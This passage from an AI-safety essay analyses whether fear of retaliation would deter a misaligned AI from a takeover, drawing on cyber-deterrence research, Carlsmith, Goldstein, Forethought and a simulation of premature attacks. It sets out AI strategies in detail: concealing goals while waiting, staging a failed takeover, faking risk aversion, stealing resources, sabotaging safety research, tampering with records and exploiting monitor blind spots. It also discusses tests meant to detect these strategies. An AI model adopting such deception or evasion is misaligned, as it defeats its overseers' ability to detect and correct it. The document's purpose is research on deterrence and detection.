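An attacker can also try to look like someone else. In the model, the most tempting parties to imitate are aggressive ones whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because a defender readily believes evidence against them. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence tried to make its cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics look North Korean. Fear of being misled this way can also keep a defender from retaliating against the usual suspect. In the early 2000s, hackers stole Army helicopter specifications, Air Force flight-planning software and plans for a NASA Mars orbiter, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend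 Themselves Against Cyberattacks*. The thefts were traced to internet addresses in China, but the United States did not retaliate. Baliga and colleagues think a key reason was the worry that somebody else was exploiting China's reputation to avoid blame.

Better detection usually helps deterrence. In the model, deterrence never weakens when the defender has fewer false alarms. It also never weakens when the defender catches more attacks, provided the defender always identifies the culprits correctly or remains just as good at telling them apart. But the defender may do better to miss an attack completely than to notice it and be too unsure to punish the real culprit, because a confusing clue makes the evidence against everyone else less convincing.

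Better detection can backfire if it doesn't also identify the attacker. In a hypothetical example, Iran learns to catch every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look like Saudi attacks. Iran is no longer sure enough to retaliate when an attack looks Saudi, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran also begins to doubt the evidence against Israel and stops retaliating against either country. Israel had been taking 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia 50%, but both now take all of them. An AI developer could make the same mistake by installing a monitor that flags many more break-ins but can't tell an AI agent from the employee whose account it uses.

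Demanding too much certainty before retaliating can also encourage attacks. Suppose the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in just a quarter of North Korean attacks. An attack that seems North Korean but lacks the snippet then looks more like a false alarm, so the United States retaliates less often to such attacks. With the paper's numbers, North Korea's chance of attacking rises from a quarter to a third. Investigators who get used to finding an AI's plans written out in its reasoning might likewise hesitate when they find nothing so explicit.

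All this assumes that the attackers know how good the defender's detection is. It also assumes that the defender decides what to do only after an attack. A defender who can commit to a policy in advance does better, and every attacker then attacks less or at least no more. But the best policy may be to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, warn that hitting back hard at every cyberattack risks punishing the wrong party. (RAND, a research organisation, has run an exercise on attributing an AI attack, which "How strongly people retaliate against AI attacks" describes.)

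### Harm too small to provoke a forceful response

Victims sometimes know who attacked them and still do little, so the premise that people would respond forcefully does not always hold. Axelrod and Iliev noted that people often discovered the Chinese army's cyber espionage, and that it continued because many targets had weak defences or had not fixed known flaws. The espionage did cause hostility, and in 2013 President Obama's national security adviser said that resolving cyber security issues would be "key to the future" of US relations with China.

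More than a decade later, American officials were still struggling with the same problem. In 2024 they began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telephone and internet companies. About six months later the hackers were still inside, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). In January 2025 the government sanctioned a Sichuan company over the spying (U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*, 2025). That December, Senator Mark Warner said he believed the hackers were "still inside", although intelligence agencies gave him conflicting assessments (Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government*, 2025). In February 2026 an FBI official called the threat "still very, very much ongoing" and estimated that the break-ins had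 affected more than 80 countries (CyberScoop's *FBI*, 2026).

Other Chinese groups have been just as hard to stop. The U.S. Treasury sanctioned a company in January 2025 for its role in break-ins by a group called Flax Typhoon. In October 2026 the United States also seized two hacking tools that Flax Typhoon and others had used against critical infrastructure (Arghire, *US Disrupts Chinese State-Sponsored Hacking Tools*, 2026). A third group, Volt Typhoon, lost a network of hijacked devices to an American operation in early 2024. It came to rely more on another set of hijacked devices, which it kept replacing, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). The spying apparently remained worthwhile despite the damage from sanctions and seizures.

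Small harms can add up because victims tend to judge them one at a time. Suppose that switching off an AI would cost its developer 50 in lost business, and that each incident does 5 of damage. A developer that weighs each incident separately will never switch the AI off, even though twenty incidents do 100 of damage, twice what switching it off would have cost. Small attacks can also do more harm in combination than they would separately. Volt Typhoon's victims include organisations in water, energy, rail and the emergency services. Footholds across all these sectors could let an attacker disrupt many of them at once, whereas a foothold in a single water company is a local problem.

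Baliga and colleagues show that giving a defender a less destructive weapon can weaken deterrence, because the defender may use it instead of the stronger one when unsure who attacked. Suppose an AI would lose 50 units of value if it were shut down and 5 if it were monitored more closely. A developer who was 70% sure of the AI's guilt might shut it down if there were no other option. If closer monitoring were also available, the developer might choose that instead, and the AI would lose only a tenth as much.

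But an AI could probably get away with less than a state can. All countries spy, and the United States has to consider how China might respond to any retaliation. A developer can retrain its own model without risking a war, so even a minor offence might bring a response that the AI would consider ruinous. The AI would also have to guess how much harm people will tolerate, and that may change after a week of bad news coverage.

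### Attacks that make the AI stronger

Small attacks can also be worthwhile for an AI that expects people to trace them and respond, if it gains more from the attack than it loses from the response. Stealing computing power, money or access, or sabotaging a rival system, could improve an AI's chance of getting what it wants later.

Such a gain can grow in proportion to the AI's prospects, in which case having more to lose doesn't make the AI more careful. In the earlier example, with a 30% chance of attribution and half its prospects at stake, an AI should refuse any gain below 15% of its prospects, so a theft of a fixed size is less attractive to an AI with more to lose. But a theft that increases the AI's prospects by 20% is worth 20 to an AI with prospects worth 100 and 200 to one with prospects worth 1,000. Both gains exceed the 15% threshold, so both AIs should go ahead.

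It helps if people can take back what the AI stole. If they do so whenever they trace the theft, the AI gets the increase only 70% of the time. Calling the proportional increase m, the theft pays if

0.7 × (1 + m) + 0.3 × 0.5 > 1

This requires m to be above about 21%, so an AI with a 10% chance of eventually taking over would need to raise that chance to a little over 12%.

States have carried out attacks of this kind. Baliga and colleagues write that China stole plans for the F-35 fighter from an American contractor and used them to build a similar aircraft faster and more cheaply. China kept the benefit after the theft was discovered. Stuxnet instead weakened the attackers' rival, though it gained them only about six months. A delay of that length could be decisive for an AI that is growing quickly and only slightly ahead of its rival, but useless to one that the rival will overtake anyway.

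This exception fits the waiting reply most naturally, because an AI that plans to act later has reason to become stronger first. It may therefore steal resources while avoiding conspicuous damage. But stolen resources are often harder to hide than a single act of vandalism, because the AI has to keep using them. For example, whoever pays for the electricity may notice an unusual bill months after the theft.

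### Attacks meant to provoke a response

Simon Lermen, who writes about AI safety, has suggested that an AI might stage a failed takeover. In one version, the AI first copies itself onto other servers. People see the attempt fail and pause other AI projects, which gives the hidden copies more time before a competitor catches up. The premise that retaliation leaves the AI worse off fails again here, because the AI benefits from the pause.

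The plan requires the AI to predict public reactions well. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 to show how hard that can be. Americans had known vaguely about earlier Soviet advances, including a missile test that August, but were not very alarmed. An American admiral dismissed Sputnik as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch." But the launch frightened the public, and the government poured money into research to catch up. Similarly, an AI that staged an attack to slow its competitors might set off a race.

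A disaster could also overwhelm governments without slowing AI development much. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of a severe pandemic, which could leave society too busy coping with the harm to regulate AI. An AI also can't count on reading the response plan in advance, because there may not be one. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost nobody is working out what to do in anticipation of a warning shot.

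For the ruse to work, people would have to believe the attack was real, pause the competing projects for long enough, miss the hidden copies, and not improve their defences in ways that ruin the AI's later plans. If each of these has a 70% chance and they are independent, the whole plan has a 24% chance of working. If failure would halve the AI's prospects, success would have to multiply them by more than two and a half for the attempt to be worthwhile. Success might do that for an AI that is about to lose to a competitor, but the gamble looks poor for most others.

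Lermen also describes a version in which the AI wants people to feel safe. Developers might train a model once with a particular instruction and once without it, and find that only the model without the instruction attempts a takeover. They would then trust the instruction to control stronger models, when the AI had only chosen to behave as if it worked. This version seems easier to carry out, since developers only have to continue something they already want to do. But an AI could gain much the same trust by behaving well, without revealing that it was capable of attempting a takeover. Staging a failure is better for the AI only if believing they have fixed a problem reassures developers more than never seeing one.

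Either version needs a moderately powerful AI. A system that people could no longer stop would not need to stage a failure, and a much weaker one could not predict how people would react. The idea is also easy to overuse, because a failed takeover would look much the same whether the AI had blundered, gambled or staged it. Lermen's more general warning is harder to dismiss. Unlike an apple whose fall a physicist is measuring, a capable AI may know what people hope to learn from its behaviour and how they will act on the result.

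### What repeated attacks give away

An optimist can reply that most of these exceptions work only for an AI that attacks rarely. Suppose that each act has a 5% chance of discovery, independent of the others. The chance that people discover at least one of twenty acts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

With fifty acts, the chance of being caught at least once rises to 92%. An AI that relies on many small thefts, or on many harms each too small for people to respond to, should therefore expect people to catch it eventually.

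The 64% figure depends heavily on the acts being independent. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the monitoring system has a blind spot covering all twenty acts, and a 5% chance that it catches every one. Each act still has a 5% chance of discovery, but the chance of discovering at least one of the twenty is also only 5%. Developers can get closer to 64% by using several monitors that fail in different ways.

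Pooling evidence could push the figure above 64%, because a strange login that means little at one company is hard to explain away when the same pattern appears at twenty. Defense Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* reports that the FBI notified at least 600 organisations that Salt Typhoon had targeted or compromised them, and that agencies in Europe and the Asia-Pacific joined a shared advisory. Kapko reports that the researchers who uncovered Volt Typhoon's newer network traced its activity back to late 2023 and notified hundreds of victims. They also warned that their count was incomplete.

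An AI may be even easier to investigate. Investigators can run the same model again in the same situation and see whether it repeats the attack, which they can't do with a human hacker. Evidence against one copy also gives them a reason to check what every other copy has done. These checks are less reliable if the AI can recognise the test or has tampered with the records, as some agents did in the incidents described in "What AI agents did in the 2026 hacking incidents".

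A high chance of eventual discovery doesn't necessarily deter the next attack. If each act brings a gain of 3 and carries a 5% risk of losing 50, the expected loss is 2.5, so the AI should keep going even though people will probably catch it in the end. Deterrence is stronger if discovering one act exposes the earlier ones and people respond to the whole series. Suppose they would take away only 5 for a single minor offence but 50 for a campaign of twenty. The first act then carries an expected loss of 0.25, and the twentieth 2.5. An AI that looks ahead would also count what each act adds to the eventual punishment, and might stop well before the twentieth. This growing punishment does much less to deter an AI that needs only one or two well-chosen thefts.

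## Whether the AI gives up or waits

Fear of retaliation, such as being shut down, makes an early attack less attractive to a misaligned AI but doesn't change its goals. The AI might never attack, because it never expects a good enough opportunity (lasting restraint). It might hide its goals until its chances improve (waiting in concealment). Or it might cooperate because people offer it something that makes cooperation the better choice (a bargain). These cases are easy to confuse because the AI behaves well at first in all of them.

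### What fear of failure can do

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) sets out when trying to take over the world would be rational for an AI. In a later essay, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, though she would then have to live on the run. Carlsmith says that whether she tries depends on how happy she is with her job (satisfaction), how much she wants the money (ambition), how much she minds lying and stealing (inhibition), and how much she fears getting caught (failure aversion).

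Writing S, A, I and F for the four, and p for the chance of success, an AI attempts a takeover if

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

Suppose A = 100, I = 20, F = 50 and S = 30. The AI attacks only if its chance of success is above about 62%. If failure brought no punishment, F would be zero and the AI would attack at any chance above 37.5%. So retaliation deters this AI when its chance of success is between 37.5% and about 62%.

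But retaliation enters the inequality only through (1 − p)F, which shrinks as the AI gets stronger. The threat of punishment lowers the value of attacking by 25 when the AI has a 50% chance of success, but by only 0.5 when it has a 99% chance, so fear of retaliation alone restrains the AI only while it is weak.

Restraint could last for other reasons. If S were 80 or the inhibition were 70, this AI would not attack even if it were certain to succeed. It would also hold back forever if its chance of success never passed 62%. Inhibitions are less dependable than they look, though. Carlsmith points out that an AI with many routes to power can look for one that its inhibitions don't cover, such as a way of misleading people that it doesn't count as lying.

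The AI has reason to wait only if it is below the 62% mark now, expects to pass it later, and has a good enough chance of getting there. A bargain requires people to raise S. In this example, a payment would be enough if the AI valued it at 50 and fully trusted people to make it.

### What waiting demands of an AI

Many misaligned AIs would be unable to wait, or would see no point in it. According to Carlsmith, an AI that seeks power in the worrying way has to make plans, act on them, and stick to them. It also has to think of taking power as an option, and care about what happens in the world over a period long enough to get power and use it.

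Waiting makes these conditions harder to meet. Carlsmith compares an AI that can't stick to a plan with a person who resolves to go to the gym every day but doesn't. The person can start again after missing a week, but an AI that reveals its misalignment once may not get another chance. If many copies are running, every copy has to keep hiding it.

An AI with a short time horizon may have no reason to wait. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a model whose goal is to get gold coins over the next six months, but which couldn't escape human control for at least a year. It has no reason to hide its goals for the sake of that escape. Companies will want AIs that can plan ahead, but maximising profit over the next year is a very different goal from maximising it over all time. If AI progress is fast, though, the chance to escape might come within six months.

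The AI will also wait only if it has enough to gain from a later takeover. Carlsmith notes that plenty of people would like a billion dollars or the presidency, yet few found a company or run for office, because trying is expensive and usually fails. Similarly, an AI that wants at least one paperclip, and can make a dozen today, gains very little from a long campaign to control the world. In another of his examples, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can make a dozen now or 10⁷⁰ after a takeover. Retaliation would never make that AI give up, because any chance of success better than about 1 in 10⁶⁹ justifies waiting.

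Modest goals don't guarantee restraint either. If the AI wants one paperclip and its current job doesn't let it make any, it loses nothing by behaving well and hoping for a better opportunity. Strict control can therefore reduce what the AI loses by waiting, because it leaves the AI with nothing worthwhile to do in the meantime.

Even a successful takeover might not be worth much to a particular AI. Carlsmith describes a model at a second-tier lab that foresees a general uprising of AIs in a few years. By then, so many systems with different goals may be competing for power that its own goals get a small share or none. If it expects an 80% chance that the uprising succeeds but only a 1% share of the resulting power, and it values power in proportion to the amount, the uprising is worth less than 1% as much to it as sole control.

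In 2023, Carlsmith estimated a roughly 25% chance that training a somewhat better-than-human, goal-directed model by standard methods would produce one that performs well largely as a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or other AIs. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but Carlsmith took all these obstacles seriously and still thought concealment fairly likely.

### The cost of waiting

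While the AI waits, people may discover its goals, training may change them, or its developer may replace it. Carlsmith illustrates the last two risks with a future model, GPT-6, that cares about some obscure data structure but can't escape. Suppose GPT-8 could escape. GPT-6 would benefit only if GPT-8 cared about the same data structure, so GPT-6 may have to influence the training of GPT-7, which must then do the same for GPT-8. If each step has an even chance of working, both will work only one time in four.

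Suppose that in a given year an AI that waits has a 90% chance of staying undiscovered, an 80% chance of keeping its goals through further training, and a 70% chance of avoiding replacement by a model that wants something else. Multiplied together, these give it about a 50% chance of getting through the year with its goals intact. Waiting is then worthwhile only if its chance of a successful takeover almost doubles each year, even if it doesn't care how soon it succeeds.

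But Carlsmith also notes that similar training methods might produce similar goals without any effort by the AI. If the AI expected its replacement to have the same goals, it could ignore the 30% risk, and its chance of success would have to rise by only about 39% a year. Developers can't tell which case applies unless they know their models' goals.

An AI that expects to lose too much by waiting may attack at once instead of giving up. This early attack would be rational, unlike the mistaken ones described in "Why some AI systems might attack too early anyway".

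### When one side is growing stronger

So far the AI has been deciding alone, but people can act first, and they may also want to negotiate. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein analyses this with the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why countries fight even though fighting destroys things both sides want. He applies it to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Far stronger systems would have no need to bargain with people.

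In the model, the AI and people compete for a pot of resources worth 1. War destroys a share d of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI has a chance p of winning, war is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to people. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from war, so any division that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting. Such a division always exists because a settlement saves the resources that war would destroy.

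The two sides may still fail to agree if they disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chance at 60%, while people put it at 10%. The AI won't accept less than 0.48 and people won't accept less than 0.72, which adds up to more than the whole pot. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI because its abilities are hard to measure and neither side has an earlier war to learn from. An AI that hides its abilities would make the problem worse.

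A shift in power can prevent a deal even if both sides know the odds. Suppose there is one pot this year and another next year, each worth 1, and that whoever wins a war this year gets what is left of both. The AI has a 10% chance of winning now but would have an 80% chance next year. War still destroys 20%. If people fight now, they expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they keep the peace, the most they can get this year is the whole pot, or 1. Next year, the AI won't accept less than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because it could expect that much from fighting. That leaves people with 0.36, for a total of 1.36. So they do better by attacking now, even if the AI offers them all of this year's pot.

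The AI would prefer peace, because war now is worth only 0.16 to it. It would promise to take just 0.5 next year, which would give people 1.5 in total and leave both sides better off than if they fought. But next year the AI could demand 0.64, and people couldn't hold it to its promise. Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, before Iraq could develop a bomb.

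The growing side gains by waiting only if the other side lets it. Goldstein adds that the other side may strike first if it expects an attack. Another way for the AI to avoid being attacked is to conceal itself, since people who don't know they have a rival see no reason to attack one. But they also see no reason to negotiate, so the AI gives up the chance of a settlement to keep growing safely.

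Whether peace is possible without promises depends heavily on the speed of the shift. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 60% next year, it could demand 0.48 and people would keep 0.52, for a total of 1.52. Peace would then be possible without any promises. With these numbers, peace without promises stops being possible when the AI's future chance passes 70%. Goldstein cites work by the political scientist James Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often bargain their way through gradual shifts. Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capabilities and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. Slower growth would also reduce what an AI gains by hiding.

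Some concessions themselves shift the balance of power. Goldstein gives the example of an off-switch. An AI that accepts one becomes weaker, and so less able to enforce whatever it received in return. Similarly, if an AI confesses to misalignment, people could then retrain it and withhold what they promised, so it needs a good reason to trust them before it confesses.

### Paying an AI to cooperate

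Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a way to make such bargains believable by reducing how much people have to offer. It starts with the problem of an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount. If this AI had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate, even if it trusted them completely. If it thought they had only a 51% chance of keeping their promise, they would have to offer more than 98%.

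Forethought, a research organisation, suggests training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Such an AI would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The particular utility function it recommends for an AI with wealth x is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx)

Here α measures how risk-averse the AI is. The function starts at 0 and levels off just below 1, so owning the universe is worth at most 1. With α = 0.01 per dollar, $394 is already worth about 0.98.

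Now suppose that people offer the AI a payment x to cooperate. It thinks they will pay with probability r and that a rebellion would succeed with probability p. A failed rebellion leaves it with nothing, and so does a broken promise. Rebelling is worth p, and cooperating is worth r times the utility of the payment. So the AI cooperates if

r(1 − e^(−αx)) > p

Solving for the payment gives

x > (1/α) × ln(r / (r − p))

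This has a solution only if r is greater than p. However much people offer, the AI has to think that they are more likely to pay than its rebellion is to succeed. The smallest payments that work when α = 0.01 are:

| Chance that people pay (r) | Rebellion succeeds with p = 0.5 | Rebellion succeeds with p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $393 | no payment works |
| 0.9 | $81 | no payment works |
| 0.995 | $70 | $529 |
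| 1 | $69 | $461 |

At p = 0.5, people can buy the AI's cooperation for a few hundred dollars even if it barely trusts them. At p = 0.99, the sum is still trivial, but the AI must be more than 99% sure of receiving it. The required trust approaches certainty as p approaches 1, and no payment can buy the cooperation of an AI that is sure to win. Forethought accepts this limit and intends the proposal for earlier systems that still have a real chance of failing.

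The payments are lump sums in today's money. $394 spread over time at a 10% discount rate is about 10 cents a day. An AI that was 10,000 times less risk-averse would want around $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks that could still be affordable, because a day of work by a superintelligent AI would be worth much more.

Too much risk aversion would encourage cheap attacks. Forethought considers an AI that can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With α = 0.01, it cooperates, because it values cooperation at 0.5 and theft at only about 0.09. If it were more risk-averse, with α above about 0.07, it would steal the $10. An AI that is too risk-averse to attempt a takeover might still commit many small, safe thefts.

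A wage also doesn't stop the AI from waiting. It can collect 10 cents a day, hide its goals, and rebel once p exceeds r. Paying it to reveal that it is misaligned would work better, because an AI that confesses gives up its chance of a later surprise attack. Forethought lists such payments among the most valuable uses of the scheme.

The chance to attack later may be worth less to the AI than it seems, because the AI has to survive until then. In the growth example from "When a small attack is worth its cost", waiting four years for an 80% chance of success was worth about 21.5% of an immediate, certain takeover. If the AI thinks there is an even chance that people will honour their offer, a confession should cost them about $56 on top of whatever the AI could earn by staying silent. The best time to make the offer is well before the AI is strong, when it still has a long and dangerous wait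 ahead.

A reader of the newsletter version of Forethought's proposal asked whether paying weak AIs would remove the warning shots, so that only unstoppable AIs rebelled. The objection is fair if AIs are paid only for good behaviour, which would have the same drawback as the threat of retaliation. Paying for confessions avoids this problem, because people can learn of the danger from a confession without anyone getting hurt.

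The proposal depends on training that may not work. Developers can teach an AI to be careful with bets of a few hundred dollars, but they can't safely test it with real opportunities to take over the world. Forethought reports that in its initial experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. However, none of the choices in those experiments gave the models a real chance to take over. An ambitious AI that understood the training might also fake risk aversion until it was free to act, and Forethought concedes that such a system would be a problem.

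Developers also control nearly everything an AI sees, so it has little independent evidence that they keep their promises. Forethought proposes that developers actually pay what they promise, starting with small sums, and build a public record of doing so. It also suggests a charitable trust with a legal duty to fulfil AIs' reasonable requests. These measures look worth trying given how little they cost, but nobody knows how much trust they would create.

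### How delay could help people

Optimists can accept that an AI would wait and still welcome the delay. If the AI does nothing harmful for four years, people get four years of its work and more time to find out what it wants. In the growth example, where the AI runs a 20% risk of discovery each year, people catch it before it attacks in 59% of cases. Raising the annual risk to 30% would increase that to 76%. This AI still wouldn't attack early, because its chance of success doubles each year, which outweighs the extra risk.

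How useful the time is depends on who does the searching. By the end of the wait, AI systems, possibly including the misaligned one, may be doing much of the safety research. Forethought warns that a misaligned AI could deliberately do poor alignment research, and that people would struggle to notice because such research is hard to judge. Four years of sabotaged research might leave people worse off than they realise. Research by systems with different training would be safer, especially if they checked each other's results.

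Hiding also limits what the AI can build. It can't openly buy computers, recruit help or rehearse an attack. If it sabotages its work to gain an advantage, its performance suffers, and Carlsmith thinks training would tend to penalize this. Most of its growth therefore has to come from power that people give it, so people can slow it down. Suppose its chance of success rose by only 20% a year instead of doubling. With an 80% chance of staying hidden and the same impatience as before, each year of waiting would reduce the value of its plan by about 14%. It would have to attack at once or give up, and with a 5% chance of success and a serious punishment for failure, giving up is clearly better.

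This is probably the best route from waiting to lasting restraint, but it goes against the way companies use AI. Forethought expects AIs to end up running companies, advising world leaders and doing a large fraction of the world's work. People would give an AI hiding its misalignment in that position most of what it needed because it had behaved so well, so it wouldn't need a secret army of machines.

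Finally, the threat of retaliation might deter the AI indefinitely. The waiting reply depends on the AI eventually getting a decisive strategic advantage, but people's defences can improve too, particularly if they have other AIs on their side. If the AI in the earlier example never gets past a 62% chance of success, it never attacks. Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to prevent any single AI from becoming so dominant that it could take over easily. He is less hopeful about avoiding a broader vulnerability, in which human control depends on AIs in general choosing not to seek power or on active efforts to stop them.

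Using AIs to deter each other works only if they don't join forces. Suppose ten systems guard against one another and each has a 10% chance of siding with an attacker. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is almost zero. If they are copies of one model, it could be close to 10%. So there is much more reason to expect retaliation to stay effective when there are several independently trained systems than when they are all copies of the same AI.

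### Telling a patient AI from a safe one

The waiting reply is hard to test because it predicts good behaviour until the AI attacks. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's treacherous turn with an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that a good God probably doesn't exist, because so much suffering seems to serve no purpose. Sceptical theists reply that God might have reasons that humans are too limited to grasp. Bostrom similarly argues that people can't conclude an AI is benevolent because it seems so, since it might be following a longer-term plan than they can understand.

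Critics of sceptical theism object that if people can't trust appearances about suffering, it is unclear which other moral judgements they can trust. Danaher thinks that fears about AI may lead to a similar problem. Either the conclusion undermines so much that the argument must be flawed, or it is another reason to worry. He criticises the argument in order to repair it, and he asks for clearer standards about what a superintelligence could plausibly do.

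His objection is strong against anyone who treats every good deed as a sign of cunning. But the comparison with sceptical theism is weakest for an AI that hides because it fears retaliation, which is the case that matters most here. Sceptical theism relies on an unlimited gap between God and people, and this AI isn't all-powerful. It behaves well because it expects an attack to go badly, so its behaviour should change if researchers change that expectation.

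Researchers can, for instance, vary how likely an attack seems to succeed. An AI with no wish for power should behave the same whether a takeover appears to have a 5% chance or a 95% chance, while a waiting AI should become more willing to act as the odds improve. Researchers can also give the AI convincing evidence that its developer will delete it tomorrow. That removes the reason to be patient, so a waiting AI should become more likely to seize whatever it can now. An AI that behaves well because it objects to lying and stealing should change much less.

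These tests work only if the AI believes them. Earlier versions of the same AI may be easier to study because, as Carlsmith notes, a model has no reason to fake good behaviour before it understands its situation, so bad goals should show up in what it does. If a strange goal appears halfway through training and disappears just as the model starts to understand how training works, developers should suspect that the model has learned to hide it.

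Offering to pay for confessions would also help distinguish an AI that is waiting from one that has given up, since a waiting AI has something to confess. But a safe AI might confess falsely to get the money. Forethought suggests watching how the AI spends its payment, which gives better evidence of what it wants than the confession alone.

Researchers can estimate how much passing a test should reduce suspicion of an AI by planting a hidden goal in one and asking a team that doesn't know the goal to find it. Suppose such teams succeed eight times out of ten and never accuse a safe AI. If people think there is a 10% chance that a new model is waiting, and it passes, they should lower their estimate to about 2%. That figure will be too low if planted goals are easier to find than ones that arise naturally. But the method gives Danaher the kind of standard he asks for, because defenders of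 the waiting theory would have to explain why a real case should be harder to catch than the planted ones.

Fake opportunities are also useful because an AI that has met many of them will doubt the real ones. If it thinks half of its apparent chances to take over are tests, an 80% chance of success becomes 40%. But fake offers of payment would be harmful because they would lower r, the AI's trust that people will pay. Forethought proposes setting aside certain communication channels in which developers never make a fake offer. Developers could then keep testing the AI with fake opportunities to rebel, while giving it a confession channel it had reason to trust.

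## Why some AI systems might attack too early anyway

A misaligned AI that plans to wait has to judge when it is strong enough to win. If many AIs make that judgement separately, the first to attack will be the one that most underestimates how much preparation it needs. So the first attack may well be premature even if nearly all misaligned AIs are patient. (An AI may also strike early on purpose because it expects its developer to replace it, as "Whether the AI gives up or waits" explains, but that isn't a mistake.)

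### The most optimistic AI goes first

*The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, a blog post by titotal (2024), is named after a video-game player who charged in before his team was ready and got everyone killed. It describes a simple simulation in which 1,000 misaligned AIs secretly prepare to take over the world. Each AI estimates how many years of preparation would give it, say, an 80% chance of success, and attacks once those years have passed. The estimates average 10 years, which is the correct answer, but they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two thirds fall between 8 and 12. The first attack most often comes at about 3.8 years and never comes close to year 10.

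An estimate below 4 years is more than three standard deviations too low, a mistake that only about one AI in 740 makes. But with 1,000 AIs, there is a 74% chance that at least one of them makes it. The average date of the first attack among n AIs is

10 − 2 × m(n)

where m(n) is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the lowest of n estimates and the true value.

| Number of AIs | m(n) | First attack, on average | Chance that the first attack is not premature |
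|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | year 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.85 | year 8.3 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | year 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | year 3.5 | practically zero |

For 1,000 AIs, the average is slightly earlier than the most common date because a few runs produce very early attacks. When titotal reran the simulation with 10 AIs, the most common date moved to 7.5 years, but the first attacker was still almost never ready. With 3 AIs, the first attacker had a decent chance of being ready, which titotal said was equal to its chance of being four or more years early. The formula gives a 12.5% chance of being ready and a 7% chance of being that early.

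This would change little even if most of the AIs were excellent forecasters. If 990 of the 1,000 knew the right answer exactly and the other ten had to guess, the first attack would still come at 6.9 years on average.

Auctions have a similar problem. The winning bidder tends to be whoever most overestimates the item's value, and Armstrong (2016) notes that bidders who know this can protect themselves by bidding less. An AI could likewise distrust an unusually low estimate of how long it needs to prepare. Suppose general evidence suggests that a takeover needs about 10 years of preparation, give or take 2, and the AI knows its own estimate is just as unreliable. It should then average the two, so an estimate of 3.5 years becomes 6.75. If all 1,000 AIs did this, the first attack would come at about 6.8 years, much later but still premature.

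An AI could also wait until it was nearly certain of winning, so that it would probably win even if it had misjudged the timing. titotal accepts that some AIs might be this cautious but sees no reason to expect all of them to be. An AI that valued control of the galaxy highly enough would attack even with a one-in-a-million chance of winning.

### Weaker systems get a head start

Developers release AIs one after another, and the early ones are weaker. titotal modelled this with releases spread over five years. In the model, the preparation time an AI needs falls from 10 years for the first release to 1 year for the last, and the standard deviation of the AI's estimate of that time falls from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median attacker struck 7.6 years too early.

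In a slower version, releases were spread over 50 years, the preparation needed fell from 100 years to 1, and the standard deviation fell from 10 years to 0.1. The AIs won in this version, but when titotal cut the initial preparation time from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again.

The difference comes from how large an error an early AI must make to attack before later ones. In the 50-year version, an accurate AI from the first release would attack in year 100, and one from the last release would attack in year 51. The first AI would therefore have to be 49 years too optimistic to attack before the last one, an error of almost five standard deviations. If an accurate first AI would instead attack in year 70, the error needed is only 19 years, or about two standard deviations. In the five-year version, it is 4 years, or little more than one standard deviation.

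A premature attack is less likely if early AIs know they are hopelessly weak and later ones improve very quickly. In the extreme case, an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable within days. titotal thinks this is very unlikely, and adds that weaker AIs might still attack before any system could make such a jump.

Sailors planning a mutiny usually understand that they are outnumbered, and keep quiet until they have the numbers. AIs might likewise become good at judging their own strength while a takeover is still far beyond them. If so, their errors will be small by the time an attack is tempting. The spread of their estimates therefore matters as much as the number of AIs, and titotal chose the spread for illustration.

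### How well AI systems judge their own chances

The AIs in these simulations are right on average, but real models have tended to overrate themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying. Every model overestimated its success rate.

Each model then received a series of nine job offers, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model could do about half of the jobs, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. After failing some jobs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. All the models chose fairly rationally given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

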